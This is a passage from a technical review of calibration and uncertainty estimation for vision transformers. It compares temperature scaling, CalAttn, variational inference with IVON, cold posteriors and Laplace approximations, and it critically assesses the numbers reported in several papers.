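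In a much larger study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found similar results. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including chest X-rays, tissue images and wildlife photographs, and tested them on natural shifts such as a new scanner or location. For networks trained from scratch, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions gave the lowest uncorrected ECE on seven of the eight tasks. Once they corrected the probabilities after training, no special loss consistently beat cross-entropy, the standard training loss. These results are averages over six architectures, only one of which was a ViT.

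In *Calibration Attention*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2025) report results for a ViT alone. They trained it on CIFAR-100 with seven loss functions, and its ECE ranged from 3.0% to 13.1%. Temperature scaling narrowed that range to 2.2–3.5%.

The effect of pretraining on calibration depends on what is compared. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet-50 on 1.3 million, 13 million and 300 million images, and its ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% respectively. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as DINOv2 and CLIP were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, and they attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size based on a further test. These findings are compatible because the first study varied the amount of pretraining and tested on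 clean ImageNet images, while the second compared extensive pretraining with none, on shifted images from more specialised tasks.

In the 2021 study, larger models tended to have slightly higher ECE on clean images but lower ECE on heavily corrupted ones. When Minderer and colleagues compared models by penalizing both errors and refusals, the larger of the two ViTs described above did better in every case because its higher accuracy outweighed its higher ECE.

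There is less evidence about fine-tuning. Longer pretraining of a large ResNet reduced its error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%, and long fine-tuning could plausibly have a similar effect on a ViT. None of these studies isolated the effect of the number of fine-tuning steps or of the fine-tuning method. For their medical models, Hekler and colleagues first trained the new head alone, then the whole network with smaller updates in the early layers. They chose the number of passes through the data by accuracy, which favoured an overconfident network in the 2017 experiment.

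### Beyond a single temperature

Other corrections can beat temperature scaling on familiar images. Isotonic regression maps the model's stated probabilities to corrected ones by fitting a flexible increasing curve, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve instead. Both gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six of Hekler and colleagues' ImageNet models. Their advantage shrank as the images became more corrupted, and temperature scaling worked better for the ViT at the highest severity.

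Calibration Attention, or CalAttn, gives each image its own temperature. A small two-layer network reduces the final class-token vector to 128 numbers and then to one positive number, the temperature, and the model divides the logits by it. This adds about 100,000 weights to a ViT-Base. The temperature starts near one for every image. The small network trains together with the ViT, so the training signal also changes the class token's representation.

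Liang and colleagues report the following expected calibration errors (ECEs) for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100. The Brier term adds one tenth of the Brier score to the loss.

| Training loss | CalAttn | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | 13.11% | 3.30% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 8.25% | 1.85% |
| Cross-entropy with Brier term | No | 6.89% | 3.49% |
| Cross-entropy with Brier term | Yes | 4.09% | 1.49% |

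With either loss, fitting a single temperature after training works better than CalAttn alone, and combining the two works best. But the baseline ViT is weak, with only 59.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.2% for the ViT-Base that Wieczorek and colleagues tested. CalAttn also raises accuracy to 63.6%, so it changes some of the predicted classes as well as the confidence.

The paper's results are also inconsistent. In a separate comparison over three training runs, the baseline's ECE is 8.5% instead of 13.1%, and CalAttn reduces it to 6.4%. Temperature scaling appears to raise accuracy from 66.2% to 67.2%, which is impossible for the same trained network. For Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the main results give an ECE of 22.1% without CalAttn and 4.4% with it. The appendix, using bins of equal size, almost exactly reverses these figures. The idea is easy enough to test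 on a well-pretrained ViT, but these numbers do not establish a new baseline.

For this ViT, better ECE also came with almost no improvement in ranking. After temperature scaling, adding CalAttn to the model with the Brier term raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 72.3% to 72.5%. For a small Swin transformer, the AUROC rose from 73.7% to 81.9%.

In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) argue that additional training losses do little for calibration. The original VOLTA used several, including one for reconstructing the input and one for separating the classes. Their simplified version keeps only the cross-entropy loss. It compares an image's features with one learned reference vector per class and applies temperature scaling after training. On CIFAR-10, they report an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 4.4% to 10.2% for the baselines, which include Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling.

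This comparison does not show where the improvement comes from, because VOLTA uses features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while the image baselines use a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The baselines' ECEs are also surprisingly high, given that one of the baselines is temperature scaling, which brought all five of Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks below 1%. The study includes no ViT. Roschewitz and colleagues' comparison of losses is better evidence for the same conclusion, because they applied each loss to the same architectures.

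### Medical images and small datasets

Good calibration on ImageNet does not guarantee good calibration on specialised images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers (ViT and BEiT) and two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasounds, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated on all four datasets.

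A shortage of images cannot be the whole explanation, since the retinal dataset is large. The authors suggest that convolutional networks are better suited to the fine local patterns in medical images. The experiment cannot confirm this because it included only two networks of each kind, and their pretraining differed.

Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections on these datasets, but its gains were comparable to those on ImageNet only for the skin images. Small datasets cause a further problem because the same few images must cover training, temperature fitting and testing. With 780 ultrasounds, the fitted temperature and the measured ECE are uncertain. Fine-tuning removed the newer models' unusual behaviour under shift. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, the ECE rose along with the error rate for every architecture, including BEiT and ConvNeXt.

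### When the temperature no longer fits

A temperature fitted on clean images can make a model worse calibrated on corrupted ones. If the model is underconfident on clean images, the fitted temperature is below one and raises its confidence. This removes the underconfidence that would have offset the overconfidence caused by the shift. Temperature scaling increased EVA's ECE by 1.8 percentage points at the fourth level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the fifth. It also increased EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, a much milder shift. The older ViT still benefited on both ImageNet-V2 and the harder ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A.

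Roschewitz and colleagues found a simple partial remedy for single models. They added texture photographs unrelated to the task to the images used for fitting the temperature. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images worked well. Adding them improved calibration under shift across their tasks, at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifts. On several tasks, however, it worsened calibration on familiar images, probably because the unrelated images favour a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every image.

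The best temperature also varies with the amount of damage. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, blanked out different shares of the pixels in ImageNet images and found that a pretrained ViT's calibration error tended to grow with the share removed. They then divided the damage into ten levels and fitted a separate temperature for each, using 200 images. This reduced the largest calibration error by 95%, using a measure based on NLL rather than ECE. The correction relied on knowing how many pixels had been removed from each image, and a hospital that receives scans from an unfamiliar machine has no comparable number for choosing a temperature.

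## Can a posterior over all the weights be learned?

Temperature scaling adjusts a network's outputs without changing its weights. Variational inference instead learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training. In 2021, a small ViT trained this way did no better than chance at classifying handwritten digits. Newer variational methods train large transformers to about the same accuracy as standard training. However, the best-documented result for a full-sized image classifier uses a distribution over the weights that is much narrower than the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

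### The variational objective

Variational inference looks for the $q(\theta)$ with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior. This divergence averages the difference between the two log-densities over draws from $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log q(\theta)-\log p(\theta\mid D)\bigr].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. By Bayes' rule, $\log p(\theta\mid D)$ equals the log-prior plus the log-likelihood minus $\log p(D)$, where $p(D)$ is the denominator that nobody can compute. Substituting this gives

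$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\bigr)=\log p(D)-\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{q}\Bigl[\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The term $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, so training can maximize just the expression in the large brackets, called the evidence lower bound.

Its first part, the expected log-likelihood, is high when networks drawn from $q$ give high probabilities to the correct labels. This part is usually higher when $q$ is narrow, because random changes to good weights usually make predictions worse. The second part subtracts a penalty for differing from the prior, which keeps $q$ from collapsing to a point. With more training images, the first part grows but the penalty does not, so $q$ becomes narrower.

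### How a Gaussian weight is trained

With a Gaussian of mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for each weight, ViT-Base has 172 million numbers to learn instead of 86 million, and $q$ ignores any correlation between weights. If the prior for a weight is a Gaussian with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, its share of the penalty is

$$\frac12\left(\log\frac{\sigma_0^2}{s^2}-1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{(m-m_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right).$$

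Kim and Hospedales (2023), in *BayesDLL*, a software library for Bayesian networks, set out the training procedure. At each step the computer draws a random number $\epsilon$ from a standard Gaussian for every weight and sets $\theta=m+s\epsilon$. It runs a batch of images through the resulting network and computes the gradient $g$ of the average loss with respect to $\theta$, as in ordinary training. With $N$ training images, the gradients for the mean and the standard deviation are

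$$g+\frac{m-m_0}{N\sigma_0^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad g\,\epsilon+\frac1N\left(\frac{s}{\sigma_0^2}-\frac1s\right).$$

Suppose the draw lies above the mean and the loss would rise if the weight went higher still. Then $g$ and $\epsilon$ are both positive, and this draw pushes $s$ down. The term $-1/s$ pushes the other way and grows as $s$ approaches zero. If the loss around $m$ is shaped like a bowl with curvature $h$, the two effects balance on average at

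$$s^2=\frac{1}{Nh+1/\sigma_0^2}.$$

With 50,000 images, a curvature of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, $s$ is about 0.014. For a weight with a curvature of only 0.001, $s$ is about 0.14, because changing that weight increases the loss less.

The practical difficulty is noise, because all the weights vary at random at the same time and each training step usually uses just one draw of them. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, list noisy gradients and unsuitable priors among researchers' explanations for variational learning's poor record on large networks.

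### The failure of 2021

In *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) trained a ViT with two layers and one attention head that represented each patch with 32 numbers. They used 48,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that even simple networks classify well. The Bayesian versions averaged their predictions over ten draws.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
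|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9% | 2.2% | 0.07 |
| Ensemble of 30 networks | 98.3% | 3.3% | 0.11 |
| Gaussian variational inference | 10.1% | 9.7% | 3.18 |
| Laplace approximation, all weights | 97.2% | 3.5% | 0.09 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 97.2% | 3.8% | 0.09 |
| Dropout with learned dropout rates | 98.1% | 2.0% | 0.06 |

Random guessing gets about 10% of the digits right, so the variational network had learned nothing useful. Its NLL was even worse than the 2.30 of a model that gives every digit a 10% probability. Replacing the Gaussian with four other distributions left the accuracy between 9.9% and 10.2%. Using a variational posterior over only the first attention layer raised accuracy to 95.9%, still below ordinary training. The method failed less badly when a small text transformer labelled parts of speech, where Gaussian variational inference was 87.1% accurate,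 compared with 97.1% for ordinary training.

The Laplace approximation avoided the collapse because it starts from a trained network, but it had worse accuracy, ECE and NLL than that network. Dropout had the best ECE and NLL, but its ECE was only 0.2 percentage points better than with ordinary training.

The ensemble's NLL is odd, because averaging the members' probabilities should give an NLL no worse than the members' average. Either the 30 members were on average worse than the single network in the first row, or the score was not computed from averaged probabilities. This result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles of ViTs.

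### Were the priors at fault?

To find better priors, Cinquin and colleagues trained 900 transformers in the ordinary way and studied the resulting weights. Weights learned from MNIST and from text were close to Gaussian, while weights learned from two synthetic datasets had heavier tails. They then repeated variational inference with priors chosen to match these distributions. On MNIST, the log-likelihood improved by 27% for the Gaussian posterior and by 6% to 33% for posteriors of other shapes. On the text task, it changed by at most about 2%.

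On MNIST, reducing an NLL of 3.18 by 27% gives about 2.32, almost exactly the score for giving every digit a 10% probability. The same calculation gives 2.32 or 2.33 for three of the four other shapes. With the better priors, the network seems to have stopped making confident mistakes without learning to recognise digits.

A second test sampled networks from the prior. These networks have not been trained on digits, so their predictions should be close to uniform. With standard priors, the entropy of the predictions ranged from about 1 to 2.3 nats, where 2.3 is the maximum for ten classes. With the matched priors, it stayed near 2.3. A Gaussian prior that seems neutral about each weight can therefore imply confident predictions from the whole network. Cinquin and colleagues concluded that priors were at least partly to blame, but they did not find one that made the method competitive, and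 they put a distribution on the attention values instead.

### A small Bayesian ViT with better results

Two years later, Karim and Dera reported in *Robust Bayesian Vision Transformer for Image Analysis and Classification* that a ViT with a Gaussian distribution over its weights was more accurate than an ordinary one. Its accuracy was 90.1% on MNIST, compared with 88.1% for the ordinary ViT, and 82.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, compared with 79.9%.

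| | ViT of 2021 | ViT of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 5 |
| Hidden units | 32 | 64 |
| Treatment of random weights | Draws from the distribution | Approximate formulas for each layer's mean and covariance |
| Weight on the KL penalty | No reduction reported | 0.00001 |
| Accuracy of the ordinary ViT | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Accuracy of the variational ViT | 10.1% | 90.1% |

Two of these differences could explain why the later network learned. Its formulas remove the sampling noise from training. It also had a much smaller penalty for differing from the prior, because the penalty was multiplied by 0.00001. The effect of this factor depends on the code. If the code sums the log-likelihood over the training set, as the paper's formula does, the prior has almost no influence. If it averages over the 60,000 images instead, the correct factor would be 1/60,000, or about 0.000017, which is close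 to the chosen value.

The reported gain is hard to interpret because the baseline, an ordinary ViT, got only 88.1% of MNIST right. The Bayesian ViT may have beaten it just because the baseline's training settings were poor. The smaller ordinary ViT from 2021 was almost eight points more accurate than this Bayesian one on an almost identical task.

Karim and Dera also added noise and adversarial perturbations to the images, the latter being small pixel changes designed to cause mistakes. Under the strongest version of a one-step attack, accuracy on MNIST was 87.0% for the Bayesian ViT and 56.5% for the ordinary one. A multi-step attack of the same nominal size should normally do more damage, but the ordinary ViT kept 80.9% accuracy under it, which suggests that the multi-step attack was not at full strength. The Bayesian network's output variance rose with the amount of noise, but the paper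 reports no ECE or NLL, so it offers no evidence of better calibration.

### Centring the prior on pretrained weights

Both of these networks learned from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST alone, whereas most practitioners start from a pretrained ViT. Kim and Hospedales set $m_0$ in the prior to each weight's pretrained value instead of zero, so the penalty discourages large changes to a network that already works. An earlier method also centred its prior on fitted weights, and Cinquin and colleagues had described it as "not strictly Bayesian", presumably because a prior should not depend on the data that will update it. Weights pretrained on other images avoid this objection.

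Kim and Hospedales tested a ViT-Large with 305 million weights and 32 × 32-pixel patches. When they trained it from scratch without any Bayesian method on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, its error rate was 73.5%. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet reduced this to 14.2%. They then compared Bayesian methods on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and used the pretrained weights as the centre of the prior.

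| Method | Error rate | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.69% | 0.267 |
| Variational inference, mean network | 8.39% | 0.257 |
| Variational inference, five draws | 8.45% | 0.260 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five draws | 8.42% | 0.258 |

Here variational inference does at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning, a very different result from the one on MNIST. The advantage of 0.3 percentage points is small, about 11 of the roughly 3,700 test photographs, and the paper gives no error bars. Averaging five draws did not improve on the mean network's NLL, so the gain did not come from averaging over the posterior. The reported ECE values, all below 0.1%, are not comparable with those in other papers because the library's formula also divides by the number of bins and the number of classes.

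### IVON

A better prior leaves the noisy optimisation as it was. IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, is an optimiser that Shen and colleagues designed to replace Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. For every weight, it stores the mean $m$, a running average of the gradient $g$, and a running estimate of the curvature $h$. Two constants control the result. The weight decay $\delta$ takes the place of the prior, and the effective sample size $\lambda$ sets how many training images the method counts. The standard deviation is always

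$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h+\delta)}}.$$

With $\lambda=N$ and $\delta=1/(N\sigma_0^2)$, this is the balance point derived above. IVON computes it directly instead of approaching it slowly by following a noisy gradient for $s$. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw the weight: $\theta=m+s\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss on a batch of images, using the drawn weights.
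3. Estimate the curvature: $\hat h=\hat g\,(\theta-m)/s^2$.
4. Update the average gradient, $g\leftarrow\beta_1g+(1-\beta_1)\hat g$, and divide it by $1-\beta_1^t$ at step $t$ to correct for its start at zero. Call the result $\bar g$.
5. Update the average curvature: $h\leftarrow\beta_2h+(1-\beta_2)\hat h+\tfrac12(1-\beta_2)^2(h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)$.
6. Move the mean: $m\leftarrow m-\alpha(\bar g+\delta m)/(h+\delta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
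7. Recompute $s$ from the new $h$.

The third step works because the gradient at $\theta$ is roughly the gradient at $m$ plus $h(\theta-m)$. Multiplying this sum by $(\theta-m)/s^2$ gives a first term that averages to zero, since draws fall equally often on either side of the mean, and a second that averages to $h$. A single estimate is very noisy, so $\beta_2$ has to be close to one, for example 0.99995.

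An estimate can also be negative, which could make the variance negative. The last term in the fifth step prevents this. If $u$ is the old value of $h+\delta$ and $d=(1-\beta_2)(\hat h-h)$, the new value is $\bigl(u^2+(u+d)^2\bigr)/2u$, which is positive whenever $u$ is.

In the sixth step, weights with high curvature move less. Adam also scales the step for each weight separately, but it divides by the square root of an average squared gradient. IVON uses the same $h$ to set both the step size and the width of the distribution, so the variances need little extra computation.

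Accuracy depends heavily on the starting value of $h$. When Shen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a starting value of 0.5 gave 92.7% accuracy and 0.001 gave 9.9%, which is no better than guessing. With $\lambda$ equal to the number of training images, 50,000, these values correspond to initial standard deviations of about 0.006 and 0.14. Weights too noisy for training to start might also explain the 2021 MNIST failure, but that ViT was not part of this experiment.

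On ImageNet, a convolutional ResNet-50 trained with IVON was 77.5% accurate with an ECE of 2.2% after averaging 64 draws. The same network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a standard optimiser for convolutional networks, was 76.6% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, the small convolutional network had an ECE of 0.8% with IVON, 5.3% with an older variational method and 1.4% as an ensemble of five. The ensemble was more accurate than the IVON network (93.6% against 92.7%) and had a better NLL (0.198 against 0.219). None of these scores used temperature scaling. IVON also trained GPT-2 text transformers with up to 773 million weights from scratch, and they predicted slightly better than those trained with AdamW, the common variant of Adam.

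### IVON on image classifiers

In 2026, Wieczorek and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Base with IVON for 50 passes through CIFAR-100. Each figure below is an average over ten training runs.

| Prediction method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Coverage at 0.5% risk | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 87.2% | 4.64% | 0.49 | 39.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean network with temperature scaling | 87.2% | 2.80% | 0.47 | 37.4% | 51.9% |
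| Average of two draws | 87.0% | 2.69% | 0.49 | 43.4% | 54.2% |
| Average of four draws | 87.5% | 1.99% | 0.46 | 44.9% | 56.0% |

Averaging four draws beats temperature scaling on every measure. Coverage at 1% risk rises by 4.1 percentage points, with standard errors of about 0.5 points on each coverage figure, so the model could answer about 410 more of 10,000 test images at the same error rate. Averaging can provide this kind of improvement, which a single temperature did not, because the draws can disagree about one image and agree about another.

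The very small ViT trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not benefit in the same way. Averaging four draws gave an ECE of 1.21%, compared with 1.11% for the temperature-scaled mean network, a difference within the error bars. Temperature scaling also had slightly better NLL and accuracy and 2.5 percentage points more coverage at 1% risk, and it needed one forward pass instead of four. The two ViTs differ in size, pretraining and dataset, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of these made averaging useful.

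The comparison also lacks several baselines. Every network was trained with IVON, so the results measure what averaging adds to an IVON network, not whether IVON beats AdamW. There is no dropout model or ensemble, and the researchers did not apply temperature scaling to the averaged predictions. They also tuned the training settings on averages of eight draws, which may have favoured averaging over the mean network.

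### Comparisons with AdamW, dropout and ensembles

An earlier study included most of these baselines, but for transformers that process images and text together. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two sizes of the BEiT-3 model on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs. The model chooses from 3,129 answers, so the task is a form of classification. They averaged predictions over 64 forward passes for both IVON and dropout, and used three networks in each ensemble.

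| Model | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AdamW | 73.6% | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Base | AdamW with dropout | 73.5% | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| Base | Ensemble of AdamW networks | 74.7% | 1.8% | 23.7% |
| Base | IVON | 73.8% | 1.8% | 24.7% |
| Large | AdamW | 78.6% | 3.9% | 32.2% |
| Large | AdamW with dropout | 78.4% | 1.8% | 34.5% |
| Large | Ensemble of AdamW networks | 79.5% | 2.0% | 37.0% |
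| Large | IVON | 78.9% | 1.8% | 37.1% |

IVON matched AdamW's accuracy with roughly half the ECE. Dropout and ensembles reduced the ECE by about as much, so IVON's clearest advantage over dropout was in coverage. Compared with the ensembles, IVON had slightly lower accuracy and similar or slightly higher coverage. It needed one training run instead of three, but 64 passes per prediction instead of three.

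Part of IVON's coverage came from a different confidence score. For selective prediction, Wieczorek and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation across the draws from the average probability of the chosen answer, which lowers confidence when the draws disagree. With the plain average, IVON's coverage fell to 23.9% for the base model and 36.0% for the large one. It then roughly matched the ensemble's coverage for the base model and was one point lower for the large model.

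The study also tested a correction after training that fits separate scaling parameters for each answer. For the base model, it reduced the ECE to 1.7% for AdamW, 1.0% for dropout and 0.8% for IVON, but the coverage gap between AdamW and IVON narrowed only from 6.1 to 4.4 points. On NLVR2, the test with sentences about pairs of photographs, temperature scaling brought the base model's ECE to about 1% with all three methods, but coverage at 1% risk was 23.4% for IVON, 16.0% for dropout and 11.6% for AdamW. These results fit the pattern on CIFAR-100. A correction that takes little compute removes most of the difference in ECE, and the posterior is more useful for deciding which questions to leave unanswered.

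### Cold posteriors

The true posterior may not be the best distribution to average over. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, changed its width with a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(\theta)\propto p(\theta\mid D)^{1/T}.$$

This temperature acts on the distribution over weights and is separate from the one that divides the logits. At $T=1$ the formula gives the posterior from Bayes' rule. A cold posterior has $T$ below one, which makes it narrower. Setting $T=0.1$ has the same effect as counting every training image ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at its peak.

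Wenzel and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample the weights of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At temperature $T=1$, the averaged prediction was worse than that of a single network trained with SGD. Accuracy and NLL improved markedly below $T=0.1$, ECE also improved, and the average still did better than the single network at $T=0.0001$. For a text model that classified film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier variational papers had often multiplied the KL penalty by factors from 1/2 down to 0.00001, which has a similar effect. They argued that if the exact posterior predicts poorly, there is no clear reason to want a more accurate approximation to it.

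Later work traced the effect to several causes. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) identifies data augmentation as the main one. Augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, but the likelihood in Bayes' rule counts each image only once. The effect disappeared without augmentation. For the text model, the posterior at $T=1$ beat an ensemble of 50 networks.

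*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, with an unsuitable prior alone, and with curation alone. Curation means leaving ambiguous images out of a dataset, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the likelihood assumes. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect, and priors that depend on the data seem to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in larger ones. Some cooling may therefore correct a faulty description of the data, but these explanations do not determine how much to use.

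### How Bayesian is the CIFAR-100 result?

In IVON, the temperature depends on the effective sample size $\lambda$, which multiplies the average loss. Users set the weight decay $\delta$ separately, so raising $\lambda$ sharpens the likelihood and the prior together, and the target is the posterior at temperature $T=N/\lambda$. Shen and colleagues recommend starting with $\lambda=N$, which gives $T=1$. They warn that a much larger value can make the distribution too narrow to be of much benefit, but they also found larger values helpful when fine-tuning transformers on very small datasets.

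The appendix of the 2026 paper by Wieczorek and colleagues lists a $\lambda$ of 5 million for ViT-Base on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 million for the small ViT on CIFAR-10. Each dataset has 50,000 training images, so each image counted about 100 times in the first case and 70 times in the second, which corresponds to temperatures of about 0.01 and 0.014. In ViT-Base, a weight's standard deviation is therefore a tenth of what it would be at $T=1$ with the same curvature.

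Augmentation might justify some of this overcounting, but the earlier papers that gave it as a reason counted each image only five or ten times. The ViT-Base distribution is better described as a cold variational approximation than as the posterior given 50,000 images. Its measured gains in ECE and coverage are evidence for averaging over a tuned amount of weight noise, not for Bayes' rule with the stated prior and data. A run at $\lambda=50{,}000$ could separate the two, but the paper doesn't report one.

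IVON does not require cooling. For the VQAv2 models, Wieczorek and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 500,000, close to the roughly 440,000 training questions, and still achieved higher coverage than with AdamW. For NLVR2, however, the 2026 paper lists a $\lambda$ of 100 million, more than 1,000 times the training set size of about 86,000 examples.

Disagreement among samples from such a cold distribution can still rank images by how uncertain their classifications are, but its size tends to understate epistemic uncertainty.

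## Is a posterior over part of the network, or one added after training, enough?

Learning a posterior with IVON requires training or fine-tuning the network with a special optimiser. Someone who already has a trained ViT can instead fit a distribution around its weights, or make only a small part of the network random. This can be enough to improve calibration. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a posterior over the last layers alone gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on six of seven datasets and about the same on the seventh. The evidence from other ViTs is weaker, mainly because few studies compare their method with both an ordinary ViT and temperature scaling.

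### The Laplace approximation

Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the training loss summed over all images, plus the weight-decay penalty. With a Gaussian prior, this is the negative logarithm of the numerator in Bayes' rule, up to a constant, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$. Ordinary training finds the weights $\theta^*$ where $\mathcal{L}$ is lowest. Close to that point, a second-order expansion gives

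$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta^*).$$

There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting the expansion into $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$ gives a Gaussian with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, so the variance is smaller in directions where the loss curves more sharply.

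For a single weight, the Laplace approximation gives a variance of $1/(Nh+1/\sigma_0^2)$, the same expression as in variational inference. It measures the curvature $h$ at one point after training, while variational inference averages $h$ over a region during training. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that the Laplace approximation therefore works on a downloaded network that someone else trained.

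Real training rarely stops exactly at a minimum, so $H$ can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Practitioners usually replace the likelihood's part of $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$G=\sum_{n}J_n^{\top}\Lambda_nJ_n,\qquad \Lambda_n=\mathrm{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^{\top},\qquad \Sigma=\bigl(G+I/\sigma_0^2\bigr)^{-1}.$$

$J_n$ contains the derivatives of image $n$'s logits with respect to the weights, and $p_n$ contains its predicted probabilities. The curvature in $G$ is never negative. With two classes, the entries of $\Lambda_n$ have size $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 but about 0.01 for one of 0.99. Images that the network classifies with near certainty therefore narrow the Gaussian very little.

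The prior's width $\sigma_0$ still needs a value. One can choose it on validation images, but the approximation also provides an estimate of the denominator in Bayes' rule,

$$p(D)\approx e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)}(2\pi)^{d/2}(\det\Sigma)^{1/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\mathcal{L}$ includes the prior's normalising constant. The $\sigma_0$ that maximises this estimate needs no validation images.

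### Storing the covariance

A full covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. At four bytes per entry, the storage for ViT-Base with 1,000 classes is as follows.

| Random weights | Form of the covariance | Numbers to store | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 86 million | Full | 7.4 quadrillion | 30 petabytes |
| All 86 million | Diagonal | 86 million | 0.34 gigabytes |
| Last layer, 768 × 1,000 | Full | 590 billion | 2.4 terabytes |
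| Last layer, 768 × 1,000 | Kronecker-factored | 1.6 million | 6 megabytes |

The Kronecker-factored version replaces the last layer's curvature matrix with two small ones. A 768 × 768 matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix describes the curvature with respect to its outputs. Multiplying one entry from each gives the approximate curvature for any pair of weights. Applying the same method to all twelve transformer layers would take about 1.2 gigabytes, but it would ignore correlations between layers.

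### Why random draws can ruin the predictions

Daxberger and colleagues warn that drawing complete networks from the Gaussian and averaging their outputs can give poor predictions with the Gauss–Newton matrix, because the matrix describes a linear approximation of the network and not the network itself.

A network with two weights and output $ab$ illustrates the problem. Suppose training ends at $a=b=1$. For small changes, the output changes by about the sum of the changes in the two weights, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount seems to have no effect. The Gauss–Newton matrix has zero curvature in this direction, and only the prior limits the Gaussian's width. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a draw near $a=2$, $b=0$ is not unusual. The linear approximation still gives an output of 1 there, but the real network gives 0. A ViT contains many such products because attention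 multiplies queries by keys.

The remedy is to predict with the linear approximation too:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,\theta)=f(x,\theta^*)+J(x)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The logits then have a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the trained network's own output and whose covariance is $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^{\top}$. With two classes, if the difference between the logits has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is approximately

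$$p\approx\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

Suppose two X-rays both have $\mu=3$, which an ordinary network would turn into a confidence of 0.95. If the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, their confidences fall to 0.93 and 0.79. The square root acts as a separate temperature for each image, so it can change which images the model rejects first, which a single temperature cannot do with two classes.

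Linearising a whole ViT takes a lot of computation. On ImageNet, $J(x)$ has 1,000 rows of 86 million numbers for each image, which would take 344 gigabytes to store in full. A last-layer posterior doesn't need this step, because the logits are already linear in the last layer's weights. Random draws of those weights are therefore safe, and the rest of the network runs only once per image.

### Last-layer posteriors on ImageNet

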